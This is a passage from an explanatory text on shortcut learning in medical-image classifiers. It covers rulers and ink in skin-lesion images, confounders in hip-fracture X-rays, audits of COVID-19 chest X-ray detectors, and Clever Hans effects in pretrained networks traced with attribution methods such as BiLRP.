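Cropping gave better results than photographing the skin without ink, so it must have done more than remove the markings. It may have removed other distractions around the mole or made the mole larger in the picture. The reason for the network's mistake is also unproven. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was especially common on melanomas in the training images, which would make it a shortcut. But dermatologists also look for a bluish-white veil over the lesion as a sign of melanoma, and a network might partly confuse violet ink with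 that veil. Counting the inked images in the training data would help to decide between these explanations.

### Scale bars, coloured patches and a blanked-out corner

Scale bars are easier to test than ink because researchers can draw them onto a finished photograph without changing any other pixels. A later study did this with a market-approved network and another set of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, using scale bars from different manufacturers. With some of the bars, the network classified more of the harmless moles as melanoma than it did in the plain photographs. This supports the idea behind the ruler claim, though the network and the kind of ruler were different.

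If coloured patches, such as plasters and stickers, appear mostly beside harmless lesions, a network could learn that a patch means "not melanoma" and miss a cancer, which is worse for the patient than an unnecessary biopsy. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found a unit in one network that responded to blue plasters and counted strongly towards the answer "other". Another unit responded to scale bars, and the network used it slightly more for "melanoma". A third responded to reddened skin and also counted towards "other".

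The method behind these results takes each unit inside the network, collects the image content the unit responds to, and uses a second model, trained on skin images, to match that content with words such as "ruler" or "band-aid". An auditor can then search the whole network for a list of known nuisances, which covers far more than looking at maps one by one. But the search can find only what is on the list, and the second model may attach the wrong word. A doctor also has to read the results. For example, the study lists reddened skin as spurious, yet redness may be a legitimate sign of some of the conditions that fall under "other".

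An attribution map can also highlight a ruler that the classifier does not rely on. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a diagnosis system for skin conditions that uses attribution maps to outline the lesion and then creates new training images from the outline. On HAM10000, a public collection of dermoscopic images, its maps kept highlighting a ruler in the upper-right corner. The paper attributes this to Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that, by its account, responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. If so, the highlight reflects the mapping method more than the classifier.

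But the same passage also cites evidence for the other explanation. It reports that classifiers stayed accurate when Bissoto and colleagues removed the lesions from images in the ISIC archive, a large public collection of skin images, and in a second collection. Rulers, ink, hair and the frame of the picture must have carried information about the diagnosis. If the classifiers were trained on intact photographs, the result shows that they relied on these surroundings. If they were trained on photographs without lesions, it shows only that the information was there to be learned.

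*CAMEO* sets the maps to zero in the top-right corner, an area 30% of the image's height and 40% of its width, or 12% of the image. That makes sense for outlining the lesion, since a ruler included in the outline would end up in every new training image. In an audit it would be a serious mistake, because it would hide evidence that the classifier may rely on the ruler, without changing the classifier. Painting out the ruler in the photographs and comparing the classifier's scores before and after would show whether it did rely on the ruler.

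### Hip fractures and the variables that have no place in the image

The shortcuts described so far could all be pointed to in the image. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that relied mainly on properties of the patient and of the hospital's routine. The study used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. An Inception-v3 network, already trained on everyday photographs, converted each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, and simpler statistical models made predictions from these numbers.

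The AUC for fractures was 0.78, which is moderately good. But the researchers could also predict all 19 other variables they tried better than chance, including the patient's sex, age and weight category. They identified the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predicted fairly well whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79). The scanner accounted for more of the variation between the images than anything else, including the bones.

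Using only facts about the hospital's routine, the researchers predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image brought no improvement. It is plausible that these facts predict fractures, because a patient who has fallen and can't stand will probably get an urgent X-ray in a different department from someone with a sore hip.

A network could therefore detect these cues. To test whether the fracture model relied on them, the researchers changed which patients were in the test set. For example, if two scanners each produced 1,000 X-rays, with 90 fractures on scanner A and 10 on scanner B, a model that recognises only the scanner would have an AUC of about 0.71. If the test set instead combined all 100 fractures with 100 X-rays without a fracture, 90 of them from scanner A and 10 from scanner B, the scanner would no longer be informative and the same model's AUC would be 0.5.

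Badgeley and colleagues matched X-rays with and without fractures on more and more variables at once. They kept the same 207 X-rays with fractures in the test set each time and chose a similar number without fractures.

| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, such as weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
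| Matched on patient variables and hospital routine | 0.52 |

In the last row, the model was not detectably better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Age and sex hardly mattered by themselves, so the model would have passed a check limited to those two variables, which nearly every hospital records.

Matching could make the task harder even for a model that examines only the bone, because a frail patient who has just fallen but has no fracture may look more like a fracture patient than a healthy 40-year-old does. The researchers partly addressed this concern by running the same kind of test on an earlier hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched patients, so a model that really detects fractures can pass such a test. The comparison is imperfect because fewer variables were available for matching in Gale's data.

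The difference between the two models is a reason not to generalize the result to all networks. Badgeley's model used features learned from everyday photographs and averaged over the whole X-ray. These features may have contained little information about a thin crack in a bone, leaving the scanner and the patient's condition as the best information available.

No spot on an attribution map would have revealed this, because a scanner affects the contrast, sharpness and noise of the whole image. Age and weight show in the bones and surrounding tissue, the same areas a fracture model should use. A map could have been bright over the hip for every patient while the model estimated little more than how old and ill the person was.

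This kind of reliance can also mislead a doctor who is unaware of it. A doctor who sees a high fracture score for an 85-year-old may raise the estimate further because of the patient's age, even though the score already reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, a small but statistically significant loss compared with the 0.86 of a model that learned from the image and the variables together.

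### When the map highlights the lung or the lesion

When a map highlights a marker, an auditor can edit the image to test whether the model relies on it. A highlighted lung is harder to interpret, because it suggests that the model is looking in the right place, but the lung area may also reveal which hospital took the X-ray. In the network that identified hospitals, about 36 of the 49 cells in an average image identified the NIH. If the lungs cover about half of the 49 cells, at least 11 of those 36 must lie over the lungs. A pneumonia model could use the hospital's traces there, and its map would still look anatomically correct.

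The right follow-up therefore depends on where the map is bright:

| What the map highlights | What else could explain it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A marker, ruler or patch of ink | The mapping method favours sharp edges | Remove the object, and add it to other images, with the patient unchanged |
| The lung, bone or lesion | Traces of the scanner, or the patient's age and condition, in the same pixels | Compare ill and healthy patients from the same scanner and department, matched on recorded variables |
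| Nothing in particular | A difference spread over the whole image | Train a separate network to name the hospital or scanner, then balance the disease rate between them and retrain |

The matched test in the second row needs records that many image collections lack. Badgeley and colleagues could run it because they had data on the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order. Matching also can't remove a cue that comes with the disease itself. Zech and colleagues point out that many hospitals use portable machines for sicker patients, so a pneumonia model that relied on signs of a portable X-ray might do well at all of them, much as a model that detects chest drains might. For such a cue, the auditor has to identify the patients the model is meant to help and test it on them separately.

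## Testing a suspected cue by changing the image: COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays

Matching patients, as in the hip-fracture study, requires good records. If a suspected cue has a clear outline, an auditor can test it more directly by editing it into or out of an image and leaving the rest unchanged. The fullest example is an audit of networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Research groups built many of these networks in 2020, often with nearly perfect scores. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt and audited such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

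### One source for the ill, another for the healthy

Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public. Most developers took them from GitHub-COVID, an online repository of images from scientific papers and websites, and added X-rays of other people from older collections. DeGrave and colleagues did the same. Their positive images were 408 X-rays of 262 patients from the repository. Their negative images were 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients from the NIH, the same American collection as in the pneumonia study.

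The hospital strongly predicted the diagnosis in the pneumonia study, but in the COVID-19 data the source predicted it perfectly, because no positive image came from the NIH and no negative image came from the repository. Any feature that distinguishes between a picture cropped from a journal article and a hospital's own file would therefore separate the two classes without error. The researchers call this worst-case confounding.

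Some published detectors had an even easier shortcut available. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) lists one that was 98% accurate on 50 COVID-19 patients and 50 healthy people. The healthy X-rays came from a collection of children's images, so the network could have scored well by recognising children.

The original detectors were hard to obtain because other groups had shared directions for building their networks instead of the networks themselves, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The auditors therefore built a representative detector and varied it to produce hundreds of models. The main one was a DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, with one output for COVID-19 and 14 for other findings. They split the data by patient and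 set aside 10% of the repository for testing, which included only about 41 positive images.

### The drop in Spain and its rival explanations

The detectors did very well on held-out images from the same two sources. The researchers ran an external test on two collections from the Valencia region of Spain. PadChest supplied 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital, and BIMCV-COVID-19+ supplied 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on these images.

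That phrase probably means that the detectors lost half of their advantage over chance. A fall in AUC from 0.98 to 0.74, for example, would reduce that advantage from 0.48 to 0.24. If the AUC itself had halved, it would be 0.49, which is no better than guessing, yet the researchers go on to discuss what the remaining performance was based on. A news article from the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, states that accuracy fell by half, which is also misleading if taken literally.

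The team then swapped the datasets, training on the Spanish images and testing on the others. They had expected a smaller gap, since all the Spanish images came from one region and one research group had published both collections, but the gap remained. The Spanish data had a milder form of the same flaw, because every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from the other, and the two covered different hospitals and years.

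A drop like this has several possible causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked three of them:

- **The network might be too complex.** They trained a smaller network, AlexNet, and a simple statistical model that used 1,024 fixed image features. The gap did not shrink.
- **Learning 15 findings at once might do harm.** Training on a single label did not help either.
- **"COVID-19" might mean different things in the two places.** Journals tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained.

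They concluded that shortcuts were the best remaining explanation. But another possible explanation is that a detector can rely on the right signs and still fail on images from an unfamiliar machine. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, show how large this effect can be. They trained a network on 300 X-rays, half of them showing COVID-19, all from one model of Fujifilm machine at one Spanish hospital. The network therefore could not infer the diagnosis from the hospital or the machine.

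| Test images (94 in each set) | Drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| Second hospital, same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream machine | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, General Electric machine | 0.335, down to chance |

The General Electric machine converts X-ray exposure into brightness on a different kind of scale from the other two machines. A network's performance can evidently fall to chance because of this difference, even if the network didn't use the hospital or the machine as a shortcut. So the drop in Spain was a good reason to suspect shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors, but stronger evidence had to come from the images.

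### What the maps highlighted

The auditors made maps with expected gradients, which compares an image with many baseline images. They used the negative X-rays from the training data as baselines. As a check, they remade some maps with baselines from the external data and got similar results.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, so the detectors may have picked up some real signs of disease. But the maps often highlighted laterality markers too, and the style of these markers differed between the two sources. They also highlighted arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the repository, as well as the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in these last three areas, which look different depending on how the patient stood and the side from which the X-ray was taken. For one positive X-ray, the map highlighted the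 bottom corners, outside the lungs, most strongly. For another, it highlighted only the diaphragm.

The colours in the published maps show each pixel's rank within its own image, not how much it changed the score. The paper also goes too far in saying that methods of this family are guaranteed to give importance to important pixels. In the earlier example f = min(t, h), integrated gradients gave zero importance to a tag that the model's score depended on.

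A few maps can easily make a detector look better or worse than it is. Janizek told the Allen School that a detector might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only after looking at many.

### Translating healthy X-rays into ill ones

The researchers also used CycleGAN, which shows what a cue looks like as well as where it is. CycleGAN is a type of generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one network to produce images that a second network, which classifies images as real or generated, will classify as real. CycleGAN contains two such pairs. Its network G turns negative X-rays into images that could pass for positive ones, and its network F does the reverse.

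Without another constraint, G could ignore its input and produce the same convincing image of a COVID-19 patient every time. CycleGAN prevents this by penalizing the difference between an original image X and its round trip F(G(X)), and it does the same for positive images. The easiest way to make convincing images while keeping this penalty small is usually to keep the patient and change only what distinguishes the two collections.

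The translated images had cloudier lungs when G added COVID-19 and clearer lungs when F removed it, as a radiologist would expect. But the networks also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

CycleGAN's training did not involve the COVID-19 detectors, so its changes show which differences were present and detectable in the data, but not which ones the detectors relied on. When the researchers gave the translated images to the detectors, the detectors reliably assigned them to the opposite class, so the changes must have included features that affected their predictions. But each translation altered lungs, markers and borders at once, so this test could not isolate the effect of the markers.

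### Swapping the markers

The auditors took one COVID-19-positive and one negative X-ray and manually swapped the rectangles containing their laterality markers, leaving the rest of each image unchanged. If the detector relied on the marker's style, the swap should lower its COVID-19 score for the positive image and raise it for the negative one.

They measured the change in log odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding d to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^d.

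Any cut-and-paste edit might change a network's output, because it leaves visible seams and covers part of the original image. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size and recorded the effect of each. The researchers who pasted a copyright tag onto a picture of a car, in the study of horse photographs, ran no such control.

A third edit tested the position of the shoulders, which were usually at the upper edge in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. The researchers moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray into the top corners. As a control, they moved 1,000 random patches of the same size to the same corners.

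| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0.001 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1,000,000 | 0.005 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 0.005 |

All three changes went in the predicted direction. The shoulder test also agreed with the maps, which highlighted the shoulders only after the move.

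The p-value is

p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

where n is the number of random patches and r is the number that changed the output more than the tested edit did, in the same direction. Adding 1 to both counts the tested edit as one of the 1,001 edits, so p can never be zero. For the positive image, p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so none of the random patches lowered the score as much as the marker did. For the other two edits, p is 5/1,001, or about 0.005, which means that four random patches had a larger effect. Some other parts of those images must therefore have mattered at least as much to the detector, unless the four patches happened to overlap the edited area.

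### How much the swap proves

The effect of multiplying the odds by a million depends on the detector's starting probability. If the detector gave the negative image a 1 in 10,000 probability of COVID-19, adding the new marker would raise this to about 99%. If it started at 1 in a billion, the new probability would be about 0.1%, and the diagnosis would still be negative. Similarly, dividing the odds by 280 lowers a probability of 99% to 26%, but a probability of 99.99% only to 97%. An auditor should therefore report the scores before and after the edit as well as the change.

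The figures in the table also come from individual images. The 1,000 patches allow a precise comparison within each image, but even more patches wouldn't show whether the result holds for other patients. To show that markers matter in general, an auditor would swap them in many randomly chosen pairs of X-rays and count how often the diagnosis changes. If the negative image's score rose in all 20 of 20 pairs, chance alone would produce that result about once in a million times.

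The random patches may have been too weak a control. Most of them contain ribs, lung or plain background, while bright lettering from another hospital might change a network's output whatever the letters look like. The best evidence against this explanation is that the score fell for the positive image and rose for the negative one. General disruption from a foreign object would not be expected to produce those opposite changes.

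The swap can't distinguish the marker's effect from that of the background around it. The exchanged rectangles also carried a little of each source's brightness and compression, and in the pneumonia study the corners of the image were especially useful for identifying the hospital. Replacing only the lettering and keeping the original background would separate the two effects. Either way, the detector responded to something in the rectangle unrelated to the lungs.

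### Shortcuts that still work at another hospital

Marker styles differ between hospitals, so a detector that relies on them will probably do worse on X-rays from elsewhere. Other cues are more consistent across datasets. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks still worked well on images from the other dataset. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both datasets. If such a cue is linked to COVID-19 in both, it raises the detector's score on the external dataset too.

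The direction of the X-ray beam is a realistic example of such a cue. The beam enters through the patient's back in the usual view (postero-anterior, or PA). Staff use the opposite view (antero-posterior, or AP) when a patient can't get into position, often because of severe illness. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, found that 83% of the positive images in their British training data were AP views, compared with 65% of the negative ones. A model that responded only to the view would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.83 − 0.65)/2 = 0.59, and it would score the same at any hospital with the same percentages of AP views in the two groups.

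By the same formula, a model that used only the patient's sex would have an AUC of about 0.52 on those data, since 61% of the positive X-rays and 58% of the negative ones were of men. Neither cue could produce an excellent score alone, but they could account for part of a mediocre one, and a network can combine them with others, such as age. Alex DeGrave, one of the auditors, described to the Allen School a system that classifies a patient as elderly and infers a higher risk of COVID-19. He said this isn't wrong in itself, but a doctor would expect the result to be based on signs of disease in the image.

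The paper concludes that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of that performance disappeared in the external test and shortcuts may explain part of what remained. This holds if shortcuts caused the whole loss, but unfamiliar X-ray machines can also lower a score, so some of the lost half may have come from real signs that the detectors could no longer detect. The maps and edits show that the detectors relied on irrelevant features, but not exactly how much of their performance came from those features.

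### Covering the lungs

In April 2020, several months before the audit, Maguolo and Nanni had tested how much a network could still learn from X-rays with the signs of disease removed. They scaled each X-ray so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then blacked out a square in the centre, up to 300 pixels wide. At that maximum width, the black square covers 69% of a square image and nearly all of the lungs.

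They then trained AlexNet to identify which of four collections an image came from. Using only the outer frame of the pictures, it separated the COVID-19 repository from the NIH images with an AUC of 0.93, and from the CheXpert collection and a collection of children's X-rays with an AUC of 0.99 each. With a smaller square, evened-out contrast and trimmed edges, the AUC against the NIH images was still 0.92. The repository's images were the hardest to classify, probably because doctors all over the world had uploaded them. The network classified 88 of the 144 correctly, and its high AUCs came partly from the fact that it rarely mistook other images for them.

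In a second experiment, they trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from two of the other collections, and tested it on the third. The AUC was 0.68 when the unseen collection was NIH, 0.62 when it was CheXpert, and only about 0.4 when it was the children's X-rays. The network classified nearly every test image as COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni think it had learned to recognize the two negative collections it was trained on and classified everything else as positive. The children's X-rays differed from those collections even more than the new COVID-19 images did, so they got higher scores. A detector like this would classify almost everyone at a new hospital as having COVID-19.

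Because these networks trained on masked images, the results show that the frame contained enough information for a shortcut, not that detectors trained on whole X-rays used it. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) raises the same suspicion about another data set. It compared 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 pre-pandemic X-rays of other pneumonias, so an image's label corresponded to its date.

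Later researchers trained detectors on whole X-rays and covered the lungs only in the test images, which does measure how much a detector relies on the lungs. Detectors pretrained on everyday photographs generally kept AUCs of about 0.8 or more with the lungs hidden. Detectors pretrained on other chest X-rays fell much closer to chance, and they also held up better on images from elsewhere. As a control, similar boxes placed at random positions lowered the scores only slightly. A box over the chest can still hide a nearby marker, and the test can't reveal a shortcut within the lung area.

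### Detectors trained on better data

The obvious remedy is to take positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals. Harkness and colleagues retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays, 8,337 of them positive, from 25 British hospitals. Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90.

| Test images | Range of AUCs for the ten designs | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| New patients from the British database | 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.75 |
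| Leeds, not used in training | 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Granada, Spain | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.71 |

The scores were much lower than in the original papers but hardly changed in Leeds, as one would expect if the source no longer indicated the diagnosis. The decline in Granada is harder to interpret. The British team counted an X-ray as positive if the patient tested positive between 14 days before and 28 days after it, while the Spanish collection allowed only 24 hours either way. The Spanish images were also all PA views, already cropped, from one type of scanner.

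The data still contained some shortcuts. Maps of correct positive answers from the best design highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but finer maps also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. Very ill patients have more tubes and wires, so these could serve as cues at any hospital. The researchers rightly say only that the detector may have relied on these features, since they did not edit the devices out of the images. They have further evidence that it relied on the view, because it raised more false alarms on AP images.

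Cropping the X-rays to the lungs before training did not solve the problem. In Leeds, the cropped versions did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the loss of annotations at the edges. In Granada, two of the three did slightly better. Tubes and signs of general frailty, such as low bone density, remain visible inside the crop. The cropped version of the best design misclassified 51% of patients with other kinds of pneumonia, compared with 40% for the uncropped version.

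The best design also confused COVID-19 with other pneumonias. When the researchers removed patients with those pneumonias from the Leeds test, its AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. It had apparently learned to recognise ill lungs more than COVID-19 in particular. Unlike a marker, lung illness is a real medical sign, but it doesn't show the doctor whether the patient has COVID-19.

*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports that another detector had an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the training hospitals and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections. The detector's positive and negative training images came from the same hospitals and months. With one fixed threshold for all four sets, it recognised only 45% to 52% of the positive cases, so a stable AUC doesn't by itself make a detector useful.

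### Good maps and surprising successes

Some studies report both high scores and maps that highlight the lungs. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* reports an AUC of 0.925 on internal test images and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets, and its Grad-CAM maps highlight lung lesions. The internal test included 38 X-rays of infected patients that the original reports had described as normal. None of the seven radiologists in the study recognised more than two of these as COVID-19, while the network recognised 17.

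This could mean that the network detected signs too faint for people to see. It wrongly flagged only 3.4% of uninfected patients, and at that rate it would have flagged about one of the 38 if it had no information about them. But the information need not have come from the lungs. A shortcut is especially suspect when experts see no disease on the X-ray, and a coarse map that is bright over the chest can't rule one out. The best design tested by Harkness and colleagues missed 99% of the 76 positive X-rays in the Granada data that looked normal to radiologists. The two studies used different thresholds and definitions of "normal", so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Matching infected and uninfected patients by scanner, view and ward would test the 17 successes better than more maps would.

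In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying the images and made maps with LRP. The areas that radiologists considered important were also relevant in the maps, but the experiments still revealed a bias from the choice of databases.

### Where the detectors stand

In 2021, DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the audited detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent", since hospitals mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia* describes a later system with a more modest purpose, assisting doctors in training. Its AUC was 0.952 on internal images and 0.859 on external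 ones. The five other methods compared in the paper also performed worse on the external images.

Harkness and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the existing detectors had limited value for front-line radiologists. The best ones were roughly as accurate as radiologists were in other studies, but they did worse than the laboratory test and often failed on patients with other lung conditions. They also missed most of the milder cases. In Granada, the best design missed about 94% of the mild cases, 70% of the moderate ones and 33% of the severe ones. Some of these cases can't be detected on an X-ray because the infection hasn't affected the lungs.

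Newer network designs are unlikely to fix the shortcuts. Janizek told Physics World that the choice of design had little effect in the audit, while changing the data had a large effect. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) also attributes the failures in Rafferty and Rajan's tests mainly to the data.

Training methods also can't easily correct for data in which source and label coincide. One popular approach, unsupervised domain adaptation, trains a network to ignore differences between sources. If every ill patient comes from one source and every healthy one from another, the signs of disease are also a difference between the sources, so the network would have to ignore them too. The auditors therefore recommend that every hospital contribute both positive and negative images, and that all the images be processed the same way. They also suggest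 predicting how severe the visible disease is instead of whether the patient is infected, which would tie the label to something in the lungs.

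## Auditing a classifier built on a pretrained network

The developers of the COVID-19 detectors usually took a network trained on labelled everyday photographs and trained all of it further on X-rays. Many developers now train only a small classifier. They run their images through a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that someone else has trained, often on millions of pictures without category labels. The model outputs a list of numbers for each image, called a representation, and the developers train the classifier on these representations.

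A small classifier built on a pretrained network can learn a shortcut only if a cue correlates with the label in the developer's own images, but the pretrained network helps determine which cues the classifier can use. If the network's representation encodes lettering strongly and lungs weakly, even a weak correlation between lettering and disease may produce a shortcut. Every classifier built on that network starts with the same imbalance.

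In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for this problem in four pretrained networks. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.) CLIP had learned to match internet pictures with their captions, and PubMedCLIP was a copy of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins had learned to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture, such as two random crops.

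### Explaining a similarity instead of a class

These networks have no output for "horse" or "COVID-19", so there is no class score to divide among the pixels. The team instead explained why a network represents two images as similar. The measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

similarity = Σ_k Φ_k(x) Φ_k(x′)

Here Φ_k(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x. A method called BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of pixels, one from each image. For each k, it computes an LRP map of Φ_k for each image and multiplies every score in the first map by every score in the second. It then adds the products for each pixel pair over all k.

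Suppose the representation is a single number, 3t + h, where t is the strength of a tag and h that of a horse. One picture has t = 1 and h = 2, which gives 5, and another has t = 1 and h = 1, which gives 4. Their similarity is the product, 20. The two tags contribute 3 × 3 = 9, the two horses 2 × 1 = 2, and the two pairings of a tag with a horse 3 and 6. The shared tag therefore contributes the most to the similarity.

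Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so the researchers added up the scores within patches and drew lines between the patches that contributed most. The method doesn't require labels or knowledge of where the images came from. But someone has to choose which image pairs to examine, and a few striking pairs can mislead as easily as a few striking attribution maps.

### Lettering on chest X-rays

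For the X-ray experiment, the team combined 342 positive and 193 negative images from the GitHub-COVID repository with 2,597 negative ones from the NIH. They split the images by patient and trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. The test set contained 70 positive and 70 negative images. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images.

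| Test images | Balanced accuracy | Negative images called COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| NIH only (all negative) | 100% | 0% |
| Repository only | 75.2% | 40% |

All the false alarms came from the repository. It supplied only 25 of the negative test images, and the classifier got ten of them wrong (40%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of positive X-rays as similar largely because both had lettering. A linear classifier can inherit this shortcut because its score is a weighted sum of an image's similarities to the training images. LRP maps of the finished classifier also highlighted annotations. Most of the evidence against COVID-19 was in the upper right corner, where the NIH images are marked. Negative images from the repository lack those markings, which would explain why the classifier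 so often called them positive.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not erase the lettering and measure the change. Their training data also had nearly the same flaw as the earlier detectors' data, since every positive image came from the repository and 94% of the negative ones came from the NIH. A network trained from scratch on these images might have learned a similar shortcut. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, traces PubMedCLIP's response to text back to CLIP and calls such networks a single point of failure. The experiments on ordinary photographs support this better than those on X-rays do, because they include a comparison with a supervised network, one trained on labelled pictures.

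### Trucks with a logo and fish with people

In the first of these experiments, small classifiers sorted photographs into eight kinds of truck. Some of ImageNet's garbage truck photographs have a logo in the lower left corner. This is the watermark that had barely affected VGG-16's answers in the work on SpRAy. BiLRP showed that CLIP relied on this logo when it represented two garbage trucks as similar, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks themselves. The researchers then pasted a similar logo into all 400 test photographs.

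The second experiment used 16 kinds of fish. Anglers often hold up their catch for the camera, and all three pretrained networks responded to the person more than to the fish. The researchers tested the classifiers separately on photographs with and without people. They reweighted the classes in the photographs with people so that a person's presence no longer indicated certain fish. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

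| Pretrained network | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo test is a proper intervention. CLIP ranked first on the original photographs but made 18 more errors on the edited ones. The answer "garbage truck" accounted for 55% of all its errors on the edited photographs, compared with less than 15% for the other networks.

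The fish results are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they look, because accuracy also fell on photographs without people. For the supervised network, it fell further on those than on photographs with people. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse when a person was present. The types of error are more informative. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified photographs with people, they chose one of the six classes that most often include people more than 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the supervised network.

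Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these cues mainly to the training methods and less to the data. Lettering and faces help CLIP match a picture to its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins compare random crops, which often cut off a logo in the corner but keep a person in the middle. This explanation fits the results, but CLIP also learned from a different set of pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

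### Factory images that became too clean

The study also covers anomaly detectors, which learn from images of flawless products and give a high score to anything unusual. One simple detector, D2Neighbors, computes the distance between a new image and the most similar flawless ones. LRP explains a score by dividing it first among those flawless images, with most going to the nearest, and then among the pixels that differ.

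Suppose a scratch differs from the nearest flawless image by 3 at one pixel, and harmless noise differs by 1 at nine pixels. With squared differences, the distance is 9 + 9 = 18, and half of it comes from noise. With plain differences, noise accounts for 9 of 12, or 75%. With fourth powers, it accounts for 9 of 90, or 10%.

The researchers also split each score by spatial frequency, which separates broad shapes from fine grain. They found that much of the irrelevant evidence lay in the fine grain. To test this, they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs that smooths out the grain. They then measured the F1 score, averaged over five products such as bottles and pills. The F1 score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct (1 is perfect).

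| Detector | F1 before | F1 after the switch | F1 after the switch, with blur built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

With squared differences, D2Neighbors went from missing 4% of defective products to missing 26%, although the images had become cleaner. Without the grain, every image had a lower anomaly score, so fewer defects reached the threshold for an alarm. A new threshold might have recovered some of the loss. PatchCore, which uses features from a pretrained network, did worst on toothbrushes, where its F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64.

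*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported Clever Hans effects in every anomaly detector it examined, although Kauffmann and colleagues present their later study as the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning.

### Repairing the shared network

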